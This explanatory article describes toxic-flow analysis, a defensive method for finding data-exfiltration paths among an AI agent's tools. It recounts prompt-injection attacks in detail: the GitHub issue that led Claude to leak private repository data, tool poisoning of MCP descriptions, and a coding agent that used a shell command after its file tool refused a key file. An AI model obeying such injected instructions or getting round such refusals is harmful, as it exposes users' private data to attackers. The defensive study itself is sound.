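# Toxic-Flow Analysis: Finding Data-Exfiltration Paths in an AI Agent's Tools

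## What attack does toxic-flow analysis look for?

Toxic-flow analysis is a security check that examines the tools an AI agent can use and warns when an attacker could combine them to steal private data. The name comes from Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich. In 2025 its researchers showed that a bug report on a public web page could make an agent publish the contents of its owner's private files. The attack worked because of what the agent's tools could do in combination, and it involved no stolen password or software bug in the usual sense.

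### Agents, tools and servers

A large language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The program gives the model a request and a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. The model replies with the name of a tool and the arguments for it, and the program calls the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model reads before its next step. The model's only information about each tool is its name, a written description and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts.

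Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. An agent might use one server for GitHub, another for a mailbox and another for a company database. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a client can ask a server what it supports before making any other request. A host application, such as a desktop chat program or a code editor, can run several clients at once. The set of servers and tools that one agent can use at the same time is its configuration. A user who adds a mail server to an agent that already has a GitHub server creates a new configuration, quite possibly one that neither server's developer has tested.

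### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

Early long-distance telephone networks carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the exchange. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that whistling stopped working when Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel. He sees the same mixing of commands and data in SQL injection, where a website visitor types database commands into a form and the database executes them. A program can prevent this by sending the database its command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database treats the input as a value whatever it contains.

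Language models have no separate channel for instructions. The developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the user's request, the web page and the email all end up in a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Developers can tell the model to ignore commands in web pages, but that warning is more text in the same sequence. It can make the model less likely to obey such commands but can't guarantee that it won't, and because a model's output varies from run to run, one successful test of the warning proves little. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise cautioned developers in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, against treating a model's response as though a firm boundary separated their instructions from untrusted content. TechRadar's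 *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes an NCSC official as seeing "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Willison, one of the people who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complains that many developers confuse it with jailbreaking, where a user coaxes a model into saying something its maker forbids. Those developers may dismiss the problem as merely embarrassing for the model vendor. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have touched the user's machine.

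### Three roles a tool can play

An injected instruction does no damage if the agent has no tool to carry it out. To steal data, an attacker needs the agent's tools to fill three roles. An untrusted source is a tool whose output may contain text an attacker wrote, such as a web-page reader or a list of bug reports open to strangers. A private-data holder is a tool that can bring confidential data into the context. An outbound sink is a tool that can send data somewhere the attacker can read it.

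People tend to underestimate sinks because a sink need not look like a "send" button. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can be one, since the request can contain the stolen text, and so can a tool that loads an image or shows the user a link to click. A tool can also have more than one role. For example, a mailbox holds private correspondence, and anyone who knows the address can put text into it.

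Academic work on agents uses similar terms a little differently. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines a source as a tool call whose output may carry attacker-controlled data, and a sink as any call that attacker-controlled input could make harmful, including calls that run code or alter files. Invariant Labs' first description of toxic flows also mentioned executing malicious code. For data theft, though, the sinks that matter are those that can send data somewhere the attacker can read it.

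### The GitHub exploit of May 2025

The standard example comes from Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025), which describes an attack on people who let an agent manage their GitHub accounts. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which are either public or private. On an ordinary public repository, anyone can file an "issue", which is a bug report or request. A "pull request" proposes a change to the project's files, and anyone can read one on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server gives an agent tools for working with repositories, issues and pull requests. Because the server acts through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes, it can also reach the user's private repositories.

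Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs built a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a small Pacman game, where they planted an issue. Willison quotes the issue in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. It calls the project amazing, says its author sadly lacks recognition, and proposes fixing this by reading the README file (the introductory page) of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter. The issue contains no code or technical trick.

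The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent listed the issues, which brought the attacker's text into its context. It then read the private repositories, as the attacker's text instructed. Finally, it opened a pull request on the Pacman project, where anyone on the internet could read it. The pull request contained the name of a private project called Jupiter Star, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

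Each of these calls is a normal use of the GitHub server. The user had asked for the list of issues, and people routinely read their own private repositories and open pull requests on their own projects. The credentials were valid throughout. Invariant Labs therefore called the problem architectural and held that GitHub could not fix it alone with a patch to the server. The threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026) describes this kind of leak as one in which every operation looks legitimate and only the pattern of data movement reveals it. One of Invariant Labs' proposed remedies is a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. To enforce it, a program has to compare two calls, because neither call breaks the rule alone.

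The roles can be split across servers, although here they were all in one. The attack corpus of *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) includes a case in which one server deposits data and another server's authorised requests send it out. Each part is harmless without the other.

A careful user could have stopped the GitHub attack, since Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default. But Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. Later evidence suggests that users who do check are not much of a safeguard either. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt that the experimenters had replaced with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic had an interest in a low figure because it was arguing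 for an automatic alternative to such prompts, but the result would matter even if the true rate were much higher.

The GitHub disclosure is limited evidence. The researchers staged the attack on their own account and gave no success rate over repeated attempts. They tested only Claude Desktop, and inferred from how such agents work that any agent using the GitHub server is vulnerable, whatever its model. Invariant Labs was also selling protection against the problem. Still, the demonstration shows that a short, rather clumsy request in a stranger's text could make a capable model of the time, using the unmodified official server, leak data publicly.

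### Willison's argument against filters

In April 2025, Willison called the mixture of private data, untrusted instructions and ways to send data out a "toxic combination". He used the phrase "lethal trifecta" in his May note on the GitHub exploit, and in a post on 16 June he made it the name for any agent that has all three capabilities. In that post, he advised avoiding the combination.

Willison's reasoning depends on his view that filters are not an adequate defence. Vendors sell filters, often called "guardrails", that try to recognise and block injected instructions, and they advertise that these catch about 95% of attacks. Willison replies that 95% is a failing grade in web security, and he later said the same of 99%. These rates are too low because an attacker chooses the wording and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, the chance that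 at least one of 20 attempts would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a 99% filter, the attacker would need about 100 attempts to have the same chance. Real attempts are not independent, and one filter may stop a whole family of them for the same reason, but a patient attacker also learns from the failures.

He then observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks of this kind reported in their own products, usually by closing the channel through which data left. This works when one company controls the whole product. Someone who assembles an agent from different sources' MCP servers has to notice the combination themselves. An automatic scan of configurations could detect it for them.

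Anthropic has since reported results, in the same August 2026 publication, that somewhat weaken the case against filters. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran tests on 72 injection scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic. None of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's "auto mode", which decides on permissions without asking the user every time. If that held generally, an agent with all three roles might be an acceptable risk. But even if the 720 trials were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of around 0.4%, and trials drawn from 72 scenarios are not independent. Willison wanted confirmation from elsewhere. He doubted that any such mode could catch an attack he suggested, in which a software package's ordinary-looking instructions for running its tests tell the agent to fetch a second, malicious package.

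OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached eligible ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, is closer to Willison's approach. It uses fixed rules to restrict outbound requests but does not stop injected text from entering the context. OpenAI intends it for people at elevated risk and accepts some loss of functionality. On current evidence, restricting requests this way seems the sounder approach when the data is valuable, because the protection does not depend on predicting what attackers will write.

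### From the trifecta to a method

In its GitHub disclosure, Invariant Labs used the term "toxic agent flow" for an indirect prompt injection that sets off a harmful sequence of tool calls. It said its own automated scanner had found the flaw. On 29 July 2025 it presented "toxic flow analysis" as a way to find such sequences before an attacker does, and released a preview in its scanner, MCP-scan (Invariant Labs, 2025). By then the company was the research division of Snyk, a security firm that had announced the acquisition a month earlier.

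The announcement contrasts agents with conventional software, in which the programmer decides which function's output goes to which other function, so a reviewer can follow the data by reading the code. In an agent, the model makes that choice as it works and may call any of its tools in any order, so testing a few typical tasks does little to show what a hostile instruction could cause. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes how the analysis first builds a graph of the possible tool sequences, marked with properties such as trust and sensitivity, and then finds and scores the dangerous ones. Invariant Labs thus built on Willison's trifecta, a list of capabilities an agent should not have together, by looking for the paths through an agent's tools that could combine them.

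Invariant Labs also called this the first principled approach to reducing the attack surface of AI applications. That claim is the company's launch-day description of its own product, and neither announcement includes the number of real flows the scanner found or its false-alarm rate.

### Tool poisoning is a different attack

People often confuse this warning with an earlier one from the same company. On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) described tool poisoning, in which the attacker writes the tool itself and hides instructions in its description. In its example, the description of a tool that adds two numbers included instructions to read a file of private keys and pass the contents in an extra argument named "sidenote". The model reads the full description, but the user usually does not. The code editor Cursor followed the instructions, and its confirmation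 dialog did not display the stolen key.

The notification lists two variants. In a "rug pull", a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. In "shadowing", one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. In the test, the description of the adding tool made the agent send all the user's emails to the attacker through a legitimate mail tool, even though the user had given a different address.

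The two attacks call for different searches. To detect tool poisoning, one can inspect tool descriptions for suspicious text and pin each approved version with a checksum, so that later changes show up. Neither measure would have found a problem with the GitHub server, because its descriptions were accurate and the attacker controlled only a piece of data. The two attacks overlap somewhat, since Invariant Labs classes tool poisoning as a special form of indirect prompt injection, and a poisoned description can start a flow that runs through other, legitimate tools. Still, a configuration with no malicious tools can contain a toxic flow, and a check for malicious tools will not detect it.

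### What a warning means

A toxic flow is a possible sequence of tool calls that leads from an untrusted source through private data to an outbound sink. A static scan looks only at the configuration, so a warning means that such a sequence exists, not that anyone has planted an instruction, that the model would obey one, or that any data has left. If the owner of the Pacman account had run a static scan the day before the malicious issue appeared, the result would have been the same as the day after.

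Invariant Labs often uses the word "detect", which can mislead because in security it commonly refers to catching an intrusion. Whether attacker-controlled content reached or influenced a sink in an actual run is a separate question, which can only be answered with a record of the run. TaintBench, the test set that accompanies *Ghost in the Agent*, tests this in 400 scenarios. Invariant Labs describes its framework as a hybrid that can also use data from running agents, so what the company calls toxic-flow analysis includes some of this work. To turn a possible flow into a confirmed flow, a tester has to carry it out, from injecting the text to receiving the data outside, as Milanta and Beurer-Kellner did with the Pacman repository.

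### Standing in 2026

Toxic-flow analysis has gained ground among practitioners. The consultancy Thoughtworks publishes a Technology Radar twice a year that rates tools and practices as Adopt, its strongest recommendation, then Trial, then Assess. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) rated the technique Assess in November 2025 and described it as still in its early stages. The April 2026 entry kept that rating but called it a "primary technique" for examining agents, strongly encouraged teams to use it, and named a scanner for the purpose, Agent Scan. Thoughtworks also extended the concern to Agent Skills, packaged instructions that a user adds to an agent, after its teams had seen similar patterns there. In November 2026, Thoughtworks' *Macro trends in the tech industry* (2026) listed toxic-flow analysis in Trial. In the same edition, agent sandboxing, which confines what an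 agent can reach, went straight to Adopt.

These placements reflect professional opinion. In Thoughtworks' *Themes in Technology Radar Vol.35* (2026), chief architect Chris Ford explains that staff nominate items they have come across in client work, and an editorial committee spends a week choosing the hundred or so most relevant. The Radar is therefore a fair guide to what experienced engineers find worth trying, but the process doesn't measure how many dangerous configurations a scanner misses or how many harmless ones it flags.

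## How does the analysis get from a list of tools to a dangerous path?

Before a scanner can carry out the two steps that Snyk Labs describes, building a graph of tool sequences and scoring the dangerous ones, it has to find the tools and label them. The full procedure looks like this:

1. List every tool that the agent can call.
2. Give each tool its roles: untrusted source, private-data holder, outbound sink, several of these or none. Call the three resulting sets of tools U, P and S.
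3. Build the tool graph, drawing an edge from tool *a* to tool *b* wherever the output of *a* could affect a later call to *b*.
4. Search for an outbound sink that both attacker-written text and private data can reach.
5. Score the flows and report them.

Most of the difficulty is in drawing the graph's edges, and the usual workaround makes the search much simpler than you might expect of a graph search.

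### Listing and labelling the tools

Listing an agent's tools can mean running other people's programs. According to Snyk's documentation, its scanner Agent Scan searches the configuration files of applications such as Cursor and Claude Desktop, connects to the servers named there and retrieves their tool descriptions. Some servers run as programs on the user's machine, and the scanner can query these only by executing whatever command the configuration file contains. Agent Scan therefore asks for consent before starting each one, and Snyk recommends scanning untrusted configurations in a sandbox. The scanner then sends the tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis.

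The list also has to include tools that come with the host application. A March blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project on tool annotations (a server's short hints about what its tools do) describes an attack that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a local code-execution tool. The post calls the code-execution tool the linchpin and notes that the danger is the same whether such a tool arrived through MCP or came with the host. A scan of the calendar server alone would have missed the code-execution tool.

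Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines a data-leak flow (TF001) by the same three roles. It counts a tool as a sink if the tool can send information back to the attacker, for example through a private message to an arbitrary phone number or a write to a public repository.

### Edges in a program and edges in an agent

Taint analysis is the established way to trace data through a program. The analyst marks inputs as tainted if they are secret or an attacker controls them, then follows them from variable to variable to see whether they reach a dangerous operation. Suppose a program reads a salary file, counts its lines and emails the count to a fixed address. The file's text flows into the counting function and the count flows into the email, so an edge joins the file to the email, and the analyst can see that it carries only a number. If the program emailed a fixed greeting instead,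 there would be no edge.

*Agent Audit* (2026) applies this technique to the Python functions behind an agent's tools. It treats a function's parameters and the model's replies as tainted, builds a data-flow graph from the parsed source code, and lowers its confidence in a finding if the code cleans the data. It then uses a breadth-first search, which explores the graph outwards one edge at a time, to check whether tainted data reaches a dangerous operation such as a shell command. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a system for finding software vulnerabilities, works backwards from the dangerous operation and collects every variable that could influence it. This is accurate but too slow for large codebases, so for deeper targets ATLANTIS searches the call graph, which records only which function calls which.

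Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFlow* that precision varies, but the edge comes from the code in each case. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) counts established frameworks such as FlowDroid, which finds leaks in Android apps, among the building blocks for analysing Agent Skills, although these frameworks were not designed for packages that mix code with natural language.

No code shows how data moves from one of an agent's tool calls to the next, because the model writes the arguments of each call from its whole context. It may copy a salary into an email, round it, translate it or spell it out in words. It may also leave the salary out and use it only to choose which tool to call next. *Ghost in the Agent* gives this as the reason classical taint tracking does not carry over to agents, since looking for matching words fails as soon as the model paraphrases.

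Putting tools on different servers does not isolate them either. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to a lack of "context-tool isolation", meaning that nothing prevents content returned by one tool from influencing the decision to call another. In their example, an instruction in a social media post leads the agent to read a file of access keys and email it out, using tools that need not come from the same developer or be designed to work together. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) makes the same point with a weather server and a banking server. The weather server cannot query the banking server, but it can return text that gets the model to do so.

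The analysis therefore assumes that each tool in a shared context has an edge to every other tool and to itself. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) states a formal version of this assumption, in which everything a model writes after reading tainted text is also tainted, and only a check outside the model can clear it. The paper adopts this rule because it is undecidable, in general, whether a given text changed a later decision.

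Fully connecting the tools deliberately overestimates how data will flow between them. Many of the edges will never carry data, and some of the resulting warnings will be false. The alternative is to guess which connections the model will make, but an attacker can influence those connections.

### Why the search becomes three questions

The graph contains a toxic flow if there are tools *u* in U, *p* in P and *s* in S, not necessarily all different, with a path from *u* to *s* and a path from *p* to *s*. This means the agent could make an outbound call that carries private data while attacker-written text is influencing it.

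The definition needs both paths because being attacker-written and being secret are separate properties. Classical analysis often puts data on a single scale from public to secret and gives any mixture the higher label. Text from a web page is public, so combining it with an access token produces something labelled secret, and the label no longer shows that a stranger wrote part of it. *ACaM* (2026), which models the capabilities of agents from their source code, avoids this by tracking injection and exfiltration separately.

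A simple algorithm can therefore start from every tool in U and follow the edges, marking each tool it reaches as open to attacker text. It does the same from P with a mark for private data. It then reports every sink that has both marks and walks back along the edges to recover the paths. Each search visits every tool and edge at most once.

Even this is more work than necessary under full connection, where every tool reaches every other. Once U and P each have a member, both marks spread to every tool, so any sink completes a toxic flow. If any of the three sets is empty, no choice of *u*, *p* and *s* exists. A toxic flow therefore exists exactly when U, P and S are all non-empty, which a program can check by reading through the list of tools once.

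The scanner need only check the complete set of tools. Under full connection, an extra tool can add a toxic flow but never break one, so if any combination is dangerous, the complete set is too. Invariant Labs makes the task sound much larger in its announcement, saying that a proper analysis has to consider the power set of the tools, meaning every possible combination. With 50 tools that is 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion. *Runaway Reaction* (2026), a paper on combining Agent Skills, also counts the orders in which an agent could use its capabilities, and its formula gives 109,600 arrangements for just eight. Both counts fairly describe what an agent might do.

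*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general form of this. Every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, but two safe sets can become unsafe when joined. Spera's counterexample has only two harmless capabilities and a rule that having both unlocks a forbidden one, and he acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known the effect. Approving servers one at a time therefore does not guarantee that the configuration they form is safe. Spera adds that a graph of simple one-to-one dependencies cannot express a rule that requires two things at once. The two marks handle such a rule, whereas a search for any path from U to S would raise an alarm for an agent that had no private data.

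Not every analysis requires all three conditions. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) defines ten forbidden combinations of capabilities for Agent Skills, including one named after the lethal trifecta. That combination consists of access to credentials, file reading and outbound network access. It omits untrusted content, which the paper treats as the way an attack arrives rather than as a capability. In the notation above, omitting it amounts to assuming that U is never empty. That is reasonable for an agent that constantly browses the web, but the rule would also flag an agent that can only read a company's own records and send mail.

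### Eight tools worked through

Suppose an agent has four servers: one for the web, one for files on the user's computer, one for GitHub and one for mail. Together they offer eight tools.

| Tool | What it does | U | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch | reads a web page | yes | | |
| read_file | reads a file on the computer | | yes | |
| write_file | writes a file on the computer | | | |
| list_issues | lists bug reports on GitHub | yes | | |
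| get_file_contents | reads a file in a repository | yes | yes | |
| create_pull_request | proposes a change on GitHub | | | yes |
| read_mail | reads the user's mail | yes | yes | |
| send_mail | sends a message | | | yes |

Two tools, read_mail and get_file_contents, are each both a source and a holder. Any tool that reads a mailbox is both, and get_file_contents can open private repositories as well as public ones with outside contributors.

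U has four members, P has three and S has two. None is empty, so the configuration contains a toxic flow. Of the 2⁸ = 256 subsets of the tools, 162 contain all three roles. A scanner that reported all 162 would be correct each time, but most of the reports would be redundant.

Counting role assignments is more informative. An attacker needs one source, one holder and one sink, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 choices. In one of them, the agent uses fetch to open a web page containing an instruction, reads a local file with read_file, and mails it out with send_mail. The three tools are different in 20 of the 24 choices. In the other four, get_file_contents or read_mail is both the source and the holder. For example, a stranger could send an email asking the agent to forward the user's last ten messages, which would require only read_mail and send_mail.

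Many of the 24 combinations contain a tool that the attack doesn't need. Removing the unneeded tools leaves eight distinct combinations, which Spera would call minimal unsafe sets. Four are pairs that combine get_file_contents or read_mail with either sink. The other four are triples that combine fetch or list_issues with read_file and either sink.

Only three of the 24 assignments stay within one server. Two are on GitHub, much as in the Pacman attack, and one is on the mail server. A reviewer who examined each server separately would miss the other 21.

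The fetch tool might also be labeled a sink, because an agent can put stolen data in the web address it requests. S then has three members, and the number of assignments rises to 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. Three of the new assignments use fetch as both source and sink. The agent calls it once to read the attacker's page and again to deliver the data, so the graph needs an edge from each tool to itself.

For the full configuration, the new label raises a count but doesn't change the verdict. It does reverse the verdict for a user who has only the web server and the file server. Under the first labelling, that user has sources and private data but no sink, so the scan finds nothing. Under the second, fetch and read_file together are enough to steal data, although each server still passes the test on its own. The verdict depends most on the labels when only one tool can fill a role.

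This arithmetic doesn't identify the most urgent flow, because all 24 paths are equally reachable in a fully connected graph. A score has to come from the tools and the data behind them. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* suggests factors such as the classification of the data, the ease of exploitation, the breadth of access and the nature of the sink, but gives no weights. Agent Scan's reports are organised by tool. According to Snyk's package page, they show the top three tools by default, with an option to show every tool that could take part in a toxic flow. Here the full list would contain seven tools, all except write_file.

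### The order of the calls

An attack depends on the order of tool calls, which a list of tools doesn't specify. The private data has to be in the context before the outbound call, or there is nothing to send. The attacker's text also has to be there before that call, because the attacker can't influence what the agent sends, or where, until the model has read it. The private data and the attacker's text can arrive in either order. An agent can call one source, one holder and one sink in six orders, and the two that end with the sink allow theft.

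The *Issue Code Reference* describes the familiar order, in which the agent reads the injected text, fetches private data at the attacker's request, then sends it. In a less familiar case, the private data is already in the conversation. For example, a user asks the agent to summarise a salary file and, a few minutes later, to check the mail. A message in the inbox asks for "the table from earlier in this conversation". The user, not the attacker, caused the private read, and did so for legitimate reasons. A defence that only watched for suspicious reads after untrusted content would therefore detect nothing before the mail went out.

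Rules applied at the outbound call cover both orders. The Model Context Protocol post mentions two such policies: blocking tools that reach the outside world in any session that has accessed private data, and tightening approvals once a tool has brought in untrusted content. Both depend on what has already happened in the session. A static scan doesn't have that information, so when an agent is free to choose its next call, the scan has to allow for either order. The definition above does this by requiring only that both paths end at the same sink.

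If an agent saves notes to long-term memory, text it read on Monday can influence a call on Friday. The security rule in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* covers this case by forbidding attacker-influenced content from passing through stored state into a later context where it drives a high-risk action. For such an agent, a list of the tools in today's session can make U look smaller than it is.

### When the graph has real edges again

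Full connection holds only for tools that share a context. Developers who divide an agent into parts create boundaries, and some edges disappear.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that defines two agents. The research agent has a web-search tool, and the operations agent has a mail tool that requires approval for every message. The research agent can hand its task to the operations agent, and both use the same stored session. The code declares all of these links, so a scan can again read the edges from it. They run from web search to the research agent, then through the handoff and the session to the operations agent, and then through the approval step to the mail tool. Without the handoff and the shared session, no path would lead from the web to the mail tool. The earlier assumption still applies inside each agent, so the graph becomes a few fully connected clusters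 joined by declared links.

The analyser AgentFlow reports a sensitive tool if a prompt can influence the agent, the agent can call the tool, and the influenced text can enter the tool's arguments. It found at least one such path in 238 (4.4%) of 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. That figure does not measure toxic flows in the sense used here, because the query does not require private data to be involved. AgentFlow also needs the source code of a program built on an agent framework, and it does not cover products such as Claude Code, whose users add servers themselves.

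Splitting the eight tools among three agents keeps any one agent from having untrusted sources, private data and a sink together. The first agent gets fetch, list_issues and create_pull_request, so it has untrusted sources and a sink but no private data. The second gets read_file, write_file and send_mail, so it has private data and a sink but no untrusted source. The third gets get_file_contents and read_mail, and has no way to send anything out. The split works even if fetch counts as a sink.

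This separation works only while nothing dangerous passes between the agents, and they can communicate without a declared link. Suppose the developer had put write_file with the web tools. That agent could save a malicious page to disk, and read_file could then load it into the context of the agent that sends mail, giving the attacker a path to a sink. When all the tools share one context, write_file makes no difference to a leak, but here it can create an edge between the agents. Messages between agents can do the same. A free-text summary of a web page can contain the attacker's instruction, whereas a reply limited to a number or a choice from a fixed list leaves much less room for one.

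A fixed workflow can remove edges from the graph because its calls run in a known order. Suppose ordinary code runs a nightly job that calls read_file for the sales figures, has a model summarise them, sends the summary with send_mail and only then calls fetch to load the day's headlines for a log. U, P and S are all non-empty, so the three-question test would raise a warning. But the only outbound message leaves before the attacker's text arrives, and if each night starts with an empty context, that text can't affect a later message. A scan that accounted for this order would draw no edge from fetch to send_mail. Such a scan can still raise false warnings. If a workflow takes one of two branches but never both, attacker text from one and private data from the other could meet at a sink in the graph but never in a single run.

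*X-AgentRed* (2026), a system for attacking agents in tests, thins out the graph in another way. It draws an edge only where one tool's effect can satisfy another's precondition, as when a search returns the message number that a reply tool needs. This is sensible for constructing attacks, since the resulting sequences have a fair chance of running, but less suitable for declaring a configuration safe. An injected sentence in one tool's output can persuade an agent to call another tool whose inputs it already has, even if the second tool doesn't depend on the first.

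### Flows that destroy instead of leak

An attacker may want to do damage rather than steal data. Invariant Labs lists this separately as TF002, a destructive toxic flow, which needs only an untrusted source and a tool that can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money. If D is the set of irreversible tools, the test under full connection is whether U and D are both non-empty. The flow doesn't need private data, so only the injection track matters in ACaM's terms. The only ordering requirement is that the source comes before the destructive call.

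In the eight-tool configuration, write_file now gets a label because it can overwrite a file the user needs. If D contains only that tool, there are 4 × 1 = 4 source–tool pairs. If D also includes send_mail, because nobody can recall a sent message, there are 4 × 2 = 8.

MCP's destructiveHint annotation doesn't reliably identify which tools belong in D. It indicates whether a tool's changes are destructive rather than additive. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a developer could honestly set the hint to false, and a scanner that relied on it would leave out send_mail. The default can instead include too many tools. The protocol assumes that a tool without annotations may be destructive, so if none of the eight tools had annotations, a scanner that applied the default literally would report 4 × 8 = 32 pairs, including pairs in which the "destructive" tool only reads a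 web page.

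## What if one tool fills all three roles?

Every toxic flow in the eight-tool example needed at least two tools. If the user adds a shell tool that runs any command the model writes, one command can download a web page, another can print a private file, and a third can upload it. The shell therefore belongs to U, P and S, and the graph of a complete attack is a single node with an edge to itself. Invariant Labs' definition of a data-leak flow notes that one tool may have all three roles.

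Adding the shell gives U five members, P four and S three, which raises the number of role assignments from 24 to 60. Of the 36 new assignments, the one that uses only the shell changes the analysis most, because it makes the shell a minimal unsafe set by itself. All 256 configurations that contain the shell are therefore unsafe, even the one where the user has removed every other tool.

A shell also lets an attack bypass the model's context. With separate tools, private data usually passes through the context on its way from the holder to the sink. A single shell command can read a file and upload it without the contents entering the context, so a check that searches the context for secrets would miss them.

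### Which argument or setting gives each role

Four common kinds of tool can have all three roles, though only some configurations give them all three.

| Tool | Untrusted source | Private-data holder | Outbound sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | a command that downloads a page or prints a stranger's file | a command that prints a file, within the account's access | a command that uploads, if the network allows it |
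| Browser | the address of a public page | the user's logins | an address or form that contains the data |
| HTTP client | the address it requests | an internal address or a stored credential | the address or body of a request |
| Code interpreter | code that downloads text, or an uploaded file | files and secrets in its environment | a setting that permits network access |

Zhao and colleagues work through the shell case with a tool named execute-command. Its commands fetch an attacker's document into the context, print a configuration file containing access keys, and post one of the keys to the attacker's server. The tool fills all three roles through the same text argument, so the only firm limits are those set outside it, on which files its account can read and which hosts it can reach.

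Researchers have shown such attacks on coding agents. *Takedown* (2025) describes a vulnerability in Cursor that let an attacker steal files, such as the SSH keys used to log in to other computers, by planting a prompt in a public Git issue. The agent read and sent the files with its built-in tools, without asking the user. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team. Routine setup steps for a harmless-looking repository led Claude Code to fetch and run a program that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands directly, without any further need for the model.

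A browser gets its private data from the user's logins. With an empty profile, it can open an attacker's page and send data out in a URL or a form, but it has no private data to send. If the user signs in, it can also read their mail and documents. Browsers normally stop one site's code from reading another site's pages, but this protection doesn't help when the model reads both and types text from one into the other.

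The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated the sending half of such an attack in November 2025, against Google's code editor Antigravity. As Willison recounts, a web page with instructions in one-pixel type led the agent to collect cloud access keys and open in the browser an address containing them. The browser could visit only listed domains, but the default list included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests. The attack did not use the user's logins. Antigravity's file tools refused to open the file containing the keys, so the agent read it with a shell command.

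An HTTP client sends web requests without displaying pages. HAL, an MCP server that acts as an HTTP client, has eight tools. Zhao and colleagues confirmed six as sources, two as sinks and none as private-data holders. That is reasonable for a client that reaches only the public web. On a company network, though, the same client may be able to open an internal wiki, and on a cloud server it may be able to query the metadata address, which can give out the server's own credentials. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's shell sandbox and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, for Codex's optional network proxy, both describe rules that by default refuse hostnames resolving to the metadata address. A tool description doesn't show where the program will run, so it isn't enough to decide whether a tool should be labeled a private-data holder.

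A code interpreter is much like a shell, but developers often run it in a container with few files and no network. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that in the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts have internet access, but by default the agent that runs after them does not. OpenAI also removes configured secrets before the agent starts. The interpreter can still read untrusted text in the repository, and the source code may be confidential, but it has no direct way to send anything out unless someone turns on internet access, which adds the missing role.

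### One tool or one server

An agent can also get all three roles from a single server whose tools each fill only one or two. The GitHub server in the Pacman attack was one example. Willison describes another, Atlassian's server, which could read public support tickets and internal records and post replies to the tickets. A Microsoft 365 server is similar, and in one of Zhao and colleagues' trials its mail tools alone were enough to leak old messages.

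If sending mail is a separate tool, the user can disable it and keep the tools that read mail. Willison similarly recommended requiring a person's confirmation before Atlassian's server posts replies an attacker could see. A shell needs a different remedy because it has no separate sending function to disable.

Supabase's database server falls between the two. General Analysis, a security company, described an attack in which instructions in a customer's support ticket led a Cursor agent to copy a table of access tokens into the ticket thread, where the customer could read it. Willison counts this as a single-server case. But the agent read the ticket, read the tokens and wrote the reply by running SQL, so a tool that accepts any SQL statement could have all three roles by itself. Supabase recommends a read-only mode, which stops the agent from writing to the database. But Cursor also provides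 a shell, and private data from the database could still leave that way.

### Why a census finds so few

Zhao and colleagues tested tools from public MCP servers and confirmed all three roles in only 2 of 12,230 tools. Another 17 tools had two roles. They also found only two servers with all three roles.

These numbers are probably too low even for the servers studied, because they count only roles that a test confirmed. The researchers put 71 servers in a command-execution category, but confirmed only 18 that could read private data, 10 that could bring in outside text and 4 that could send data out. Some of those servers may permit only certain commands, but a tool that runs arbitrary commands with network access can do all three. Also, about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers could not easily obtain.

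The server count also looks low by the paper's own definitions. The trials used a Gmail server, with one tool that reads mail as a source and another that sends it as a sink. Because the paper classes reading a user's mail as private access, that server should have all three roles. The Microsoft 365 server should too, and any server that offers one of the two tools with all three roles must, which makes at least three servers.

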